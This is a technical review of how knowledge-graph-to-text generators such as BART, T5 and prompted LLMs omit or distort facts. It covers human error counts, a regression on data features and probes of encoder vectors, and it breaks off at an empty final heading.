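Ten of the T5-large texts had corrupted names or values, or relations that contradicted the graph. Nemotron-3-Ultra made no such errors, but all nine of its faulty texts contained unsupported elaboration, meaning plausible details that the graph does not state. Typical examples from the full set of outputs are "official language" where the graph only has "language", and "plays for" where it has "club".

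The judges flagged only one of the 12 elaborations in the sample, so their scores make the prompted models look more faithful than people found them. The evidence that the prompted models omit less is stronger, since the annotator found a missing triple in 11 texts from T5-large and in one from Nemotron-3-Ultra.

### Comparison with rule-based systems

In two earlier studies, people counted the omissions made by fine-tuned, prompted and rule-based systems. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (Warczyński, Lango and Dušek, 2025) used the language model Llama 3 70B to write rules as short Python programs, each for a particular set of relations. For a new graph, the system looks for a rule that covers all its triples. If there is none, it applies the rule that covers the most, then repeats this with the remaining triples. Any triple that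 no rule covers becomes a plain "subject predicate object" sentence.

This procedure passes every triple to some rule, which a neural generator does not guarantee. It can still omit a fact if a rule's code ignores part of its input.

In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025), several instances of a language model designed, wrote and tested a complete program without any human-written texts to learn from. The table gives the human counts from both studies.

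| System | Type | Texts checked | Texts with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | fine-tuned | 75 | 14 (19%) |
| Llama 3 70B | prompted | 75 | 5 (7%) |
| Rules by Llama 3 70B | rule-based | 75 | 6 (8%) |
| BART | fine-tuned | 100 | 25 (25%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | prompted | 100 | 6 (6%) |
| Program by GPT-4.1 | rule-based | 100 | 6 (6%) |

In both studies, the fine-tuned model omitted content in about three to four times as many texts as the prompted model, and the rule-based system did about as well as the prompted one. All 75 graphs came from subject areas in the training data, so unfamiliar subjects cannot explain BART's 19% omission rate. The annotators did not know which system had written each text, but only one person judged each of the 225 texts in that study.

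These rates are not directly comparable with the 10% for T5-large, because the samples may contain different proportions of large graphs. The measured rate also depends heavily on how omissions are counted. When Lango and Dušek used Llama 3.3 70B to judge the full test set, asking it one question about omissions per text, it reported omissions in 52.6% of BART's texts, about twice the human figure.

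An advantage of rule-based systems is that someone can trace an omission to a line of code. Two programmers edited the GPT-4.1 program to correct the omissions that the annotators had found. They succeeded every time, almost always within five minutes.

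## Predicting omissions and distortions from features of the data

Nobody can trace a neural generator's omissions to a line of code, but its errors may still follow patterns in the input, as they do with graph size. Faille and colleagues (2024) tested twelve features of the data, including how often an entity occurs in the training data and where it first appears in the graph. A program can measure all twelve before generation starts, so good predictions would make it possible to warn users about entities at risk of being omitted or distorted.

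### A corpus of annotated errors

The researchers started with 16,657 graphs from WebNLG and 6,000 from KELM, taking 1,000 KELM graphs for each size from one to six triples. They trained BART only on WebNLG. The KELM graphs added a wider range of entities, and the researchers didn't use KELM's own machine-written texts.

The order of the triples can change BART's output, so the researchers gave it most graphs in several orders. They used every order for graphs of two or three triples and six random orders for larger ones, which made 93,488 inputs. Some orders of the same graph produced the same text, and removing these duplicates left 71,644 pairs of graph and text, or about three different texts per graph.

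The automatic detector from the 2021 study then searched every text for missing entities. Three master's students in language processing spent 587 hours labelling the entities in 12,886 of the texts by hand. The last three rows of percentages refer to these hand-labelled texts.

| | WebNLG training | WebNLG development | WebNLG test | KELM | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated texts | 35,373 | 4,534 | 6,367 | 25,370 | 71,644 |
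| Flagged by the detector | 5,526 (16%) | 661 (15%) | 3,440 (54%) | 23,533 (93%) | 33,160 (46%) |
| Labelled by hand | 5,526 | 661 | 3,440 | 3,259 | 12,886 |
| Texts with an omission | 1,285 (23%) | 170 (26%) | 2,146 (62%) | 2,648 (81%) | 6,249 (48%) |
| Texts with a distortion | 699 (13%) | 96 (15%) | 2,556 (74%) | 3,167 (97%) | 6,518 (51%) |
| Texts with either | 1,892 (34%) | 255 (39%) | 3,194 (93%) | 3,167 (97%) | 8,508 (66%) |
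| Omitted entities | 1,374 | 176 | 3,087 | 4,459 | 9,096 |
| Distorted entities | 734 | 104 | 4,746 | 3,450 | 9,034 |

About 83% of the omitted entities and 91% of the distorted ones come from the WebNLG test set and KELM. The corpus therefore mostly records how BART handled graphs outside its training data.

The annotators read texts that already looked suspicious, so the percentages for hand-labelled texts are not BART's error rates. Dividing the number of faulty texts they found by the number of all generated texts gives minimum rates. At least 3.6% of the texts for WebNLG training graphs omit an entity, compared with at least 34% for test graphs. These figures count some graphs several times, because reordering a graph's triples can change its text, and each different text is counted.

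One number in the KELM column may be a mistake in the published table. The number of texts with a distortion equals the number with an omission, a distortion or both, which would mean that every KELM text with an omission also has a distortion. In the WebNLG training column, only 7% of the texts with an omission also have a distortion.

### How reliable the labels are

To measure how far the annotators agreed, the researchers compared their labels on a sample of 100 texts. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

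- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The three pairs of annotators had kappa scores between 0.56 and 0.69. Suppose each annotator marks 70% of entities as mentioned, 15% as omitted and 15% as distorted. Two annotators would then agree on 53.5% of entities by chance, and a kappa of 0.56 to 0.69 would mean that they agreed on about 80% to 86%. The researchers call this substantial agreement, although a widely used scale counts values up to 0.60 as moderate. They don't report kappa separately for omissions and distortions, so it is unclear which label is less reliable.

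Some labels are debatable even when the annotators followed their instructions. Faille's thesis reproduces the worked examples they received. In one, about the baseball pitcher Lee Jae-hak, the list of entities includes "Human". The example marks this as an omission because the generated text doesn't contain the word, although hardly any writer would point out that a pitcher is human. The same text has "Vietnamese High School" where the data have "Daegu High School". The example marks this as an omission too, but the researchers list "The Columbus Records" for "Columbia Records" as a distortion.

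Another example lists both "Buzz Aldrin" and "Edwin E. Aldrin Jr" as entities. The text uses only the full name, and the example marks "Buzz Aldrin" as omitted even though both names refer to the same astronaut. A predictor can't be expected to reproduce decisions like these from the position or length of a name.

The researchers acknowledge that the choice of texts adds a bias. The annotators labelled every WebNLG text that the detector had flagged. For KELM, they labelled about 14% as many texts as the detector had flagged. They apparently read none of the 38,484 texts in which it found nothing missing.

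The corpus therefore probably lacks many small distortions, such as 1996 written instead of 1997, because the detector's loose string matching accepts them. They enter the corpus only if the detector found something else missing in the same text. The matching tolerates more wrong letters in a long name, so the selection depends on the number of characters, which is one of the twelve features.

### The twelve features

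Five of the features describe the graph and the entity's place in it, six describe the entity itself, and one describes the training data. The table shows their values for three entities from the graph about Nurhan Atasoy, one for each of the annotators' labels.

| Group | Feature | Nurhan Atasoy | Istanbul | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Number of triples | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Graph | Category, such as Athlete or Food | not reported | not reported | not reported |
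| Graph | Position of the entity's first occurrence | first triple | second triple | third triple |
| Graph | Number of occurrences | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Graph | Role | subject | both | object |
| Entity | Type in DBpedia | person | city | country |
| Entity | Number of characters | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Entity | Whether it is a date | no | no | no |
| Entity | Whether it is a number | no | no | no |
| Entity | Pattern of capitals, small letters, digits and other characters | Xxxxxx_Xxxxxx | Xxxxxxxx | Xxxxxx |
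| Entity | Pattern of vowels (V) and consonants (C) | CVCCVC VCVCVC | VCCVCCVC | CVCCVC |
| Training data | Frequency in the WebNLG training set | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| | *Annotators' label* | *distorted* | *mentioned* | *omitted* |

The corpus contains many groups of inputs that differ only in the order of their triples, so comparing the labels within each group would isolate the effect of position. The researchers don't report such a comparison.

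KELM graphs have no category, so the model can identify them by their blank category feature. BART made far more errors on these graphs than on the graphs it was trained on.

None of the features records the relation, such as "residence" or "award", or whether another triple makes a fact redundant. For example, the triple that gives Atasoy's residence as Istanbul arguably makes the one that gives it as Turkey redundant.

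### How the regression works

Logistic regression turns the features of an entity into a probability P that the generator will get it wrong. It multiplies each feature value x by a weight b, adds up the results, and converts the sum z into a number between 0 and 1:

- z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ
- P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A feature with named values, such as the role, becomes several yes-or-no variables. Training finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable.

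The main attraction of the method is that its weights are easy to interpret. Increasing a feature with weight b by one unit multiplies the odds of an error by e^b. If the weight for "object only" were 0.7, an entity with this role would have about twice the odds of an error as an otherwise identical entity without it. A risk of 20% (odds of one to four) would rise to 33% (odds of one to two).

This simplicity limits the regression, because each feature contributes to the sum independently of the others. If a late position made errors more likely only for dates, the regression could not represent this unless someone added a feature for late dates.

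Faille and colleagues trained one regression for omissions, one for distortions and one for both together. For each, they randomly chose 90% of the errors for training and kept the other 10% for testing. The results were unstable, so they repeated the process with three random seeds and reported the average F1 for the error class.

| Error to predict | F1 on training data | F1 on test data |
|---|---|---|
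| Omission | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Distortion | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Either | 0.72 | 0.76 |

An F1 of 0.37 could mean that the regression found 37% of the omissions and that 63% of its warnings were false. The score is just as low on the training data, so the regression could not fit omissions even there, and overfitting does not explain the result.

The test is probably somewhat easy, because a random split can put the same entity from the same graph in the training data in one order and in the test data in another. The researchers don't report how much the scores varied between seeds, so small differences, such as the one between 0.72 and 0.76, may mean nothing. The difference between 0.37 and 0.59 is much larger, and it also appears in the training scores.

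### The features that mattered for distortions

The researchers name four features as most relevant to distortions: where the entity first occurs, how many times it occurs, its role, and the number of triples. All four describe the graph. Training frequency is not among them, although one might expect a generator to misspell rare names most often.

That doesn't rule out an effect of frequency. The researchers published no weights, so frequency may have had a moderate effect without ranking in the top four. Related features can also share an effect. For example, an entity from KELM will often be rare or absent in WebNLG, and the blank category may already capture part of the resulting risk.

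Without the weights, we can't tell the direction of any of the four effects, such as whether early or late entities are more likely to be omitted or distorted, or whether repeating an entity makes these errors less likely. The four features also overlap. An entity can be both a subject and an object only if it occurs at least twice, and it can appear in the sixth triple only if the graph has at least six triples.

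The effect of graph length may partly be an artefact. For their other experiments, the researchers kept only texts with at least one error, and the regression seems to use the same data. A graph with one triple has two entities, so if its text has a distortion, at least half of them are distorted. For a graph with eight entities, the minimum is one in eight. In such data, entities from short graphs will tend to have a higher error rate even if BART handles short graphs better.

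This also explains how graph size can matter a great deal in the counts by Priyanka and colleagues but help little in predicting omissions here. Those counts include texts without errors, so they measure how often a text of a given size omits a fact. If every text in the data has an omission, the regression only predicts which entity is missing.

### Comparison with a trivial rule

A score of 0.37 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Suppose that a program ignores the features and marks every entity as an error. It finds all the errors, so its recall is 1. Its precision is p, the share of entities that are errors. Its score is therefore

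- F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information about the individual examples can't do better than this on average. If it marks c of n entities at random, and a of the n are errors, it will find c × a/n errors on average. Its expected score is

- F1 = 2(c × a/n) / (a + c)

When entities are marked as errors at random, the expected F1 score rises with the share marked, so the best strategy is to mark every entity. If 24% of entities are errors, marking a random half scores about 0.32, and marking every entity scores 0.39.

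Applying the rule to the corpus requires knowing p. Neither the paper nor Faille's thesis gives the total number of entities, although they could be counted in the published corpus. The next table is therefore only an illustration. It assumes that the regression used texts with at least one error of the relevant kind and that each text's graph has six entities, as the Atasoy graph does. The last column gives the share of errors at which the rule would match the regression.

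| Error to predict | Errors per affected text | Estimated p | F1 of the rule | F1 of the regression | p for equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1.46 | 24% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 23% |
| Distortion | 1.39 | 23% | 0.38 | 0.59 | 42% |
| Either | 2.13 | 36% | 0.52 | 0.76 | 61% |

On these assumptions, the regression does no better than the rule for omissions but clearly better for distortions. The combined score of 0.76 is a smaller improvement on 0.59 than it seems, because the rule also scores higher when there are more errors to find. The regression beats the rule by 0.21 for distortions alone and by 0.24 for omissions and distortions combined.

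The result for distortions doesn't depend much on the number of entities per graph. With five, the rule would score 0.45 for omissions, 0.43 for distortions and 0.60 for both. With eight, it would score 0.31, 0.30 and 0.42. Five may be more accurate for KELM, whose reordered inputs had about 4.2 triples on average, although texts with errors probably come from larger graphs. The rule would match the regression on distortions only if the graphs had about three entities on average.

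The result for omissions is more fragile. If the regression also used the hand-labelled texts without errors, p would be much lower, and the rule would score about 0.21 for omissions, 0.21 for distortions and 0.38 for both. A score of 0.37 for omissions would then be a real, if modest, improvement. However, in a control experiment on the same corpus, a classifier tried to detect omissions from the vectors of an untrained encoder. It scored 0.31 on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so 0.37 is well within its range.

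### The effect of the threshold

Very different predictors can also have the same F1. The rule reaches about 0.37 with a precision of 0.23 and a recall of 1. A model with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.25 would have about the same F1, but most of its warnings would be correct. The researchers give no precision or recall for the regression, so it isn't clear which of these it resembles.

The balance depends on how high the probability must be before the regression marks an entity. Lipton and colleagues proved that, if the probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best achievable F1. For a weak predictor with a best F1 of 0.40, that threshold is 0.20. Standard software uses 0.5, and Faille and colleagues don't mention another value.

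A made-up example shows how much the choice of threshold can change the score, even with the same features. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 entities are omitted, and that the features separate 300 risky entities, with an omission rate of 45%, from 700 safer ones, with a rate of 15%. At a threshold of 0.5, the regression marks nothing and its F1 score is 0. At 0.25, it marks the 300 risky entities, 135 of which are omitted, and its F1 score is 0.50, compared with 0.39 for the trivial rule of marking every entity.

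If the study used the standard threshold of 0.5, the omission score of 0.37 may understate how well the features can predict omissions. A better threshold could also raise the distortion score, but probably by less, because the features are stronger predictors of distortions and so push more probabilities above 0.5.

### The gap between 0.37 and 0.59

Omissions and distortions are about equally frequent in the texts that contain them, and the trivial rule scores almost the same for both. A difference in frequency therefore can't easily explain why omissions are harder to predict. Using the same generator, corpus, features and method for both, the researchers found a clearer pattern in distortions than in omissions.

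The combined score is still evidence that omissions are related to the features. Omissions make up half of the errors in the corpus, so a model that found every distortion, missed every omission and raised no false alarms would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Marking some of the other entities as errors at random wouldn't raise this, as long as fewer than half of all entities are errors. The combined regression scored 0.76 on the test data and 0.72 on the training data, so it must have identified omissions better than chance.

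The features may help to separate entities at risk from safe ones but be poor at separating omissions from distortions. When a model is trained to predict omissions alone, a distorted entity presumably counts as a non-error even if its features closely resemble those of an omitted one. Training on both kinds of error together removes this conflict.

Faille and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the information needed to detect omissions lies only in "more complex non-linear features". The regression can't establish this, because it would score just as badly if omissions depended in a simple way on something the twelve features leave out, such as the relation. Training a more flexible model, such as a decision tree, on the same twelve features would test the conclusion directly, but the researchers don't report doing so. They did detect omissions from BART's internal vectors, but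 those contain much more information than the twelve features, so this result doesn't show that non-linear features are needed.

### Newer generators

The regression covers only one generator, a fine-tuned version of BART, an older model from 2019. This version had a BLEU score of only 31 on the WebNLG test set. Priyanka and colleagues measured 54.2 for T5-large on the 2020 test set, but part of the gap may come from differences in how the two studies computed BLEU.

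As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the regression on a newer model. One obstacle is that newer models make far fewer errors to learn from. Nemotron-3-Ultra omits something in one text in 110, so collecting 1,000 texts with omissions would require generating and checking about 110,000.

The closest later test of an input feature is a September 2026 study by Kochelka and colleagues, which examined whether models make more mistakes when the facts are implausible. They compared 912 sets of true facts with false versions, made by swapping in other real entities, and fictional versions, which used invented entities. The average faithfulness score, out of 5, was 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for false ones, so plausibility had very little effect on errors overall.

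A factual error in the data can cause individual distortions. When the data gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, despite an instruction to preserve every value. None of the twelve features in the 2024 study would have identified this risk.

Kochelka and colleagues also asked each model whether the input was true, fictional or false. The next table gives the percentage of texts by the three smallest models in which a judge found a missing fact or a wrong entity. The first figure is from Kimi K3 as judge and the second from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

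| The model's classification of the input | Missing fact | Wrong entity |
|---|---|---|
| True | 9.7 / 3.2 | 2.1 / 3.7 |
| Fictional | 7.1 / 2.4 | 4.7 / 5.7 |
| False | 8.1 / 3.1 | 3.4 / 5.1 |

According to both judges, wrong entities are most common and missing facts least common when the model classified the input as fictional. This loosely resembles the 2024 result, in which an input feature was also associated with more wrong names but not with more omissions. However, the rows mostly compare different models. Tiny Aya classified 78% of its inputs as fictional, while Gemma 4 E2B classified 94% as true, so the pattern may only reflect which errors each model tends to make.

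The study also identified a problem with repeating the regression using automatic labels. On 648 human-scored texts, Kimi K3 gave higher scores than the human annotators did, by 0.35 points for true facts and 0.16 for false ones. The difference of 0.19 is about four times the effect of false facts measured with the same judge. A language model used to label omissions could likewise make more mistakes on long graphs or rare names, and those mistakes would then appear in the regression as the generator's.

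## Signs of omission and distortion inside the encoder

Besides studying the twelve data features, Faille and colleagues tested whether omissions and distortions can be detected in the vectors of BART's encoder before the decoder generates its first word. They first checked whether the errors come simply from how the generator selects words.

### Four ways of choosing the next word

At each step, the decoder gives every possible next token a probability, and a separate rule picks one. The researchers compared four rules:

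- Greedy decoding takes the most probable token.
- Beam search continues the five most probable partial texts side by side and outputs the best complete one.
- Top-k sampling draws at random from the 50 most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9.

They used each rule on the same 500 graphs from the WebNLG test set and labelled all 2,000 texts by hand. They then compared the texts for each graph in pairs. The overlap is the number of entities that both texts omit, divided by the number that at least one omits. If one text omits only Turkey and the other omits Turkey and Istanbul, the overlap is 1/2. The table gives the mean over all graphs.

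| Rules compared | Omitted entities | Distorted entities |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and beam search | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Greedy and top-k | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Greedy and top-p | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Beam search and top-k | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Beam search and top-p | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Top-k and top-p | 0.63 | 0.79 |

If two rules omit equally many entities, an overlap of 0.53 to 0.63 means roughly 70% to 77% of the entities omitted under one rule are also omitted under the other. The same calculation gives 82% to 90% for distortions. Most errors therefore occur under both rules, but about a quarter of the omissions under one rule do not occur under the other.

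The researchers don't explain how they scored graphs for which neither text omitted anything. If they counted these as perfect agreement, the overlap among actual omissions is lower than reported. They also didn't compare two runs of the same sampling rule, so some of the disagreement may be due to random draws.

The encoder's vectors for a given input are the same under all four rules, so an omission that appears under every rule must have another cause. Faille and colleagues examined the encoder for this reason. But the decoder's network also stays the same, since the rules change only how the output is chosen from its probabilities. If the decoder always gives "Turkey" a low probability, all four rules will tend to omit it, even if the encoder represented Turkey well.

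### Evidence that decoding matters

*Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, an earlier study of similar generators, found that a complete text was often available but not chosen. The study tested T5 and BART on short lists of slots, such as the restaurant data. It examined cross-attention, the weights that determine how much the decoder draws on each part of the encoder's output at each step.

In one example, the input includes the platform Xbox, but the generated text never mentions it. When the decoder is about to end the text, it attends strongly to "Xbox" and weakly to the other slots. The omitted value is still distinguishable in the encoder's output, and the decoder uses it, but assigns a higher probability to ending the text than to adding another phrase.

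The researchers used such patterns to estimate which slots each text had missed. Their program generated ten candidates by beam search and chose the one with the fewest apparent errors. The table gives the slot error rate, which here includes repeated slots.

| Model and data | Greedy | Beam search | Beam search, choice by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, restaurants | 1.60% | 2.85% | 0.04% |
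| BART-base, restaurants | 1.97% | 3.39% | 0.08% |
| T5-small, video games | 1.65% | 0.95% | 0.49% |
| BART-large, video games | 5.50% | 1.78% | 1.41% |

The encoder was the same in every column. On the restaurant data, its vectors must have contained enough information for a nearly error-free text in almost every case, so most of those errors arose after encoding. BART-large, the size that Faille and colleagues used, improved less. It often corrupted names, as in "Transportal Tycoon" for the game *Transport Tycoon*. Still, using hand-written rules to choose among its candidates reduced the error rate to 0.27%.

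This may not hold for WebNLG. The restaurant inputs use the same few slots in training and testing, while most omissions in the 2024 corpus come from graphs outside BART's training data. An encoder could represent familiar slots well but unfamiliar entities badly.

Decoding order can also matter. *What Gets Unmasked First?* (Wang, Devasier and Li, 2026) studies LLaDA, a masked diffusion model that starts with a row of blanks and repeatedly fills the one it can predict most confidently, instead of writing from left to right. After fine-tuning on WebNLG, LLaDA often chose the full stop early in decoding, and the share of content words chosen before the first full stop fell from 60.9% to 17.8%. Choosing the full stop early fixes the length of the text before most of its content, so some facts may no longer fit.

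Wang and colleagues reduced the model's confidence in sentence-ending tokens so that they appeared later, and the share rose to 89.9%. They report that BLEU rose from 44.3 to 53.7, although another of their tables gives only 47.2 for what seems to be the same setting. They did not count omissions with and without the change, so its effect on omissions is plausible but unmeasured.

### Replacing an entity and measuring the change

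Faille and colleagues examined the encoder with two probes, which test whether some information can be recovered from a model's vectors. The first requires no training and is based on the idea that the encoder represents an omitted entity only weakly. If so, replacing that entity with an "unknown" token, a placeholder with no specific meaning, should change the encoding of the graph very little.

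The probe has four steps:

1. Encode the original graph and average its vectors into a single vector of 1,024 numbers. The researchers averaged the tokens of each entity and relation first, and then averaged the results.
2. Replace the omitted entity with the unknown token, and encode and average the graph again.
3. Do the same for each correctly mentioned entity, one at a time.
4. Measure how similar each altered graph is to the original.

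The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows:

- sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For a graph g, an omitted entity o and K mentioned entities m, the probe checks whether

- sim(g, g without o) > (1/K) × the sum over all m of sim(g, g without m)

Here is an invented example for the graph about Nurhan Atasoy, with vectors of two numbers instead of 1,024. The vector of the original graph is (3, 4).

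| Entity replaced | Annotators' label | New vector | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | omitted | (4, 4) | 0.99 |
| Istanbul | mentioned | (5, 2) | 0.85 |
| Reşadiye | mentioned | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| 2691.0 | mentioned | (1, 4) | 0.92 |

The average similarity for the three mentioned entities is 0.91. Replacing Turkey changed the vector less, with a similarity of 0.99, so this graph would support the idea.

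### Results of the similarity probe

The next table gives the percentage of cases in which the inequality held for BART, using the hand-made labels. A result of 50% is supposed to mean that the probe can't separate errors from mentions.

| Source of the graphs | Omissions | Distortions |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG training | 64% | 70% |
| WebNLG development | 72% | 68% |
| WebNLG test, seen | 61% | 47% |
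| WebNLG test, unseen | 52% | 45% |
| KELM | 77% | 47% |
| All | 68% | 44% |

The overall result is clearly above 50% for omissions. For distortions it is below 50%, which would mean that replacing a distorted entity changes the encoding slightly more than replacing a correct one. The researchers conclude that the encoder represents the two kinds of error differently.

The overall share of 44% is hard to accept, because an overall share can't be lower than the share in every part. Weighting the parts by their number of distorted entities gives 48% or 49%. The safer reading is that the probe doesn't separate distortions from mentions outside the training and development graphs.

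For omissions, the probe nearly fails on unseen WebNLG data, at 52%. Faille and colleagues suggest that BART encodes unfamiliar graphs less distinctly. That doesn't fit the KELM result, which is the highest even though BART wasn't trained on KELM either.

Treating 50% as the point of no separation is also a problem, because the probe compares one entity with the average of several others, and a single influential entity can pull that average down. Suppose a graph has six entities and is mainly about one person, who appears in almost every triple. Replacing the person lowers the similarity to 0.80, while replacing any of the other five lowers it only to 0.96. If the generator omitted one of those five, the average for the mentioned entities would be 0.93, and the inequality would hold. An entity picked at random would pass the test 83% of the time, whatever the quality of its encoding.

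Real graphs are probably less extreme, but many WebNLG graphs centre on one entity. If generators rarely omit that entity, some of the 68% could come from the structure of the graphs. Running the same probe on an untrained encoder would measure this effect, but the researchers report no such control.

### A trained classifier

The second probe is a small neural network that learns to recognise errors. Its input is the encoder's representation of a graph and of one entity in it, averaged as before. Its output is the probability that BART's text mentions the entity correctly. The researchers built it in two forms:

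- One layer: P = σ(w · x + b)
- Two layers: h = σ(Wx + c), then P = σ(v · h + d)

Here x is the input, and σ is the S-shaped function that logistic regression uses to turn a sum into a probability. The one-layer form is therefore a logistic regression on the encoder's numbers instead of the twelve data features. The two-layer form first computes a set of intermediate values, h, which lets it respond to combinations of numbers. The researchers tried between 10 and 1,000 of these values and chose 1,000 for both omissions and distortions.

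The texts were split into 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. Some errors in the test texts involved entities that had no errors in the training texts. The table gives the F1 score for finding errors.

| Error to find | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Distortion | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Either | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Entity absent from the graph (upper bound) | 0.91 | 0.97 |

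The regression on data features had scored 0.37 for omissions and 0.59 for distortions. The vectors are therefore much more informative than the features, especially about omissions, though the two experiments used different data splits.

The one-layer result is also evidence against the claim that identifying omissions requires non-linear features. A classifier with no non-linear combinations reached 0.60 when given the encoder's vectors. The second layer helped, but most of the improvement over 0.37 came from better inputs.

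Faille and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors that the classifier finds and the share of correct mentions that it recognises. Guessing gives 0.50, and the two-layer classifier scored 0.77 for omissions. If 20% to 30% of the entities are omitted, an F1 of 0.69 and a balanced accuracy of 0.77 together imply that it finds only 55% to 60% of the omissions but that 80% to 90% of its warnings are correct, which is good enough to be useful.

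The published balanced accuracies for distortions are inconsistent. The two-layer classifier scores 0.79 in one table and 0.84 in another, although its F1 is 0.79 in both.

### The upper bound

An entity that isn't in the graph is an extreme case of one the encoder fails to represent. The researchers therefore trained the same kind of network to distinguish entities in a graph from entities taken at random from elsewhere in the data. They used 18,000 graphs and 198,000 entities, and the two-layer version reached an F1 of 0.97.

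This shows that the averaged vectors usually indicate which entities a graph contains. However, this test is easier than finding omissions because a random entity often comes from a different topic. A classifier could reject an airport for a graph about an art historian based on topic alone, without identifying the exact names in the graph.

The same network could test more directly whether the encoder loses omitted entities. For example, researchers could give it the Atasoy graph and check whether it classifies Turkey as present. If it usually classified omitted entities as absent from their graphs, the encoder would have lost them. If it usually classified them as present, they would have been lost after encoding. Faille and colleagues don't report this test.

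### Ruling out simpler explanations

A classifier can score well without detecting omissions, by memorising its training examples or learning that BART has trouble with certain names. The researchers ran three checks for this.

In the first check, they shuffled the labels in the training data. The classifier's F1 fell to 0.00 and its balanced accuracy to 0.50, which means it marked nothing as an error. They conclude that the original classifier hadn't just memorised its examples. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that only memorised its examples would also do badly on a correctly labelled test set after training on shuffled labels.

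The second check, which used an encoder with random weights, is stronger. The classifier's mean F1 for omissions was only 0.31, and its mean balanced accuracy was 0.49, no better than guessing. An encoder with random weights still gives different names different vectors, so a classifier that only needed to tell names apart should have done better. The information about omissions must depend on what BART learned in training.

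This doesn't show what that information is. A trained encoder also makes it easier to recognise that an entity is a country, for example, or that a graph is unlike those in the training data. BART makes far more errors on unfamiliar graphs, so a classifier could do fairly well just by detecting unfamiliarity. This can't be the full explanation, since the classifier also works within each collection. Its balanced accuracy for omissions is 0.71 on WebNLG training graphs, 0.77 on unseen test graphs and 0.79 on KELM. But graphs within a collection also vary in how unfamiliar they are.

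The third check used only entities that BART mentions in some texts and omits or distorts in others. A classifier that has learned to flag a name every time it appears will fail on these entities.

| Labels used | Errors tested | F1, all entities | F1, variable entities | Balanced accuracy, all | Balanced accuracy, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | omissions | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
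| By hand | distortions | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.79 or 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Automatic | reported omissions | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

For omissions, F1 rises from 0.69 to 0.81 on the variable entities, but balanced accuracy falls slightly, so the higher F1 probably reflects a larger share of omissions among these entities rather than an easier task. The classifier still does much better than guessing, so it can't be relying only on names that are always omitted. It could still be relying on names that BART usually omits, such as nine times out of ten.

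In the last row, where the labels came from the automatic detector, balanced accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.63. This drop is more worrying because it suggests that much of that classifier's success came from recognising particular entities. The detector fails on some names every time they appear, and a classifier can learn to predict those failures.

### No transfer between omissions and distortions

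If omissions were just severe distortions, a classifier trained to detect one should also detect the other. Faille and colleagues tested this by running each classifier on the other's test set. The table gives F1 for the two-layer classifier, with balanced accuracy in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on omissions | Tested on distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.69 (0.77) | 0.22 (0.48) |
| Distortions | 0.27 (0.51) | 0.79 (0.79) |

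Both exchanges reduced the result to chance level. The one-layer classifier did no better, scoring 0.19 and 0.26. The researchers conclude that the two errors differ in nature and that the encoder represents them differently.

How strongly the experiment supports this depends on how the researchers treated distorted entities when they trained the classifier to find omissions, which they don't describe. If they counted distorted entities in the same texts as non-errors, they trained the classifier to leave distortions unmarked, which would partly explain the low score. If they removed those entities from the omission data, the failure to transfer is much stronger evidence.

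The result still shows that a classifier can distinguish the two errors. If distorted and omitted entities had the same kind of vectors, training could not have made a classifier mark one and ignore the other.

The similarity probe separates omissions from mentions but mostly fails on distortions, while the classifier does better on distortions than on omissions. The researchers attribute this to the classifier's ability to use non-linear differences. That can't be the main reason, because the one-layer form of the classifier also does better on distortions, at 0.71 against 0.60. A simpler explanation is that the similarity probe measures only how much an entity contributes to the average vector. A distorted entity could contribute a normal amount and still have a recognisable pattern in its numbers.

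### The T5 results

Faille and colleagues repeated both probes on T5-small, which has 60 million parameters, compared with 400 million for their version of BART. For T5's texts, they used labels from the automatic detector instead of hand labels. The detector flagged an omission in 28,084 of 72,498 texts.

| Generator | Labels | Similarity probe | Classifier F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
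| BART | omissions, by hand | 68% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| BART | automatic | 66% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| T5 | automatic | 89% | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows. The classifier does about equally well on both generators, while the similarity probe does much better on T5 than on BART. On unseen WebNLG graphs, the probe still scores 81% on T5, compared with 44% on BART with the same kind of labels. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the probe's success depends on the encoder or on how it was fine-tuned.

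The T5 results show that the method can be applied to another encoder, but they are weak evidence about real omissions because the detector raises so many false alarms. The researchers also compared the BART classifier trained on automatic labels with those trained on manual labels. The predictions correlated at 0.70 for omissions but only 0.07 for distortions, so the T5 experiment provides almost no information about distortions. The automatic labels also led the BART classifier to rely heavily on particular entities. The T5 classifier may do the same, but the researchers don't report the test on variable entities for T5.

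### Why a probe can't locate the cause

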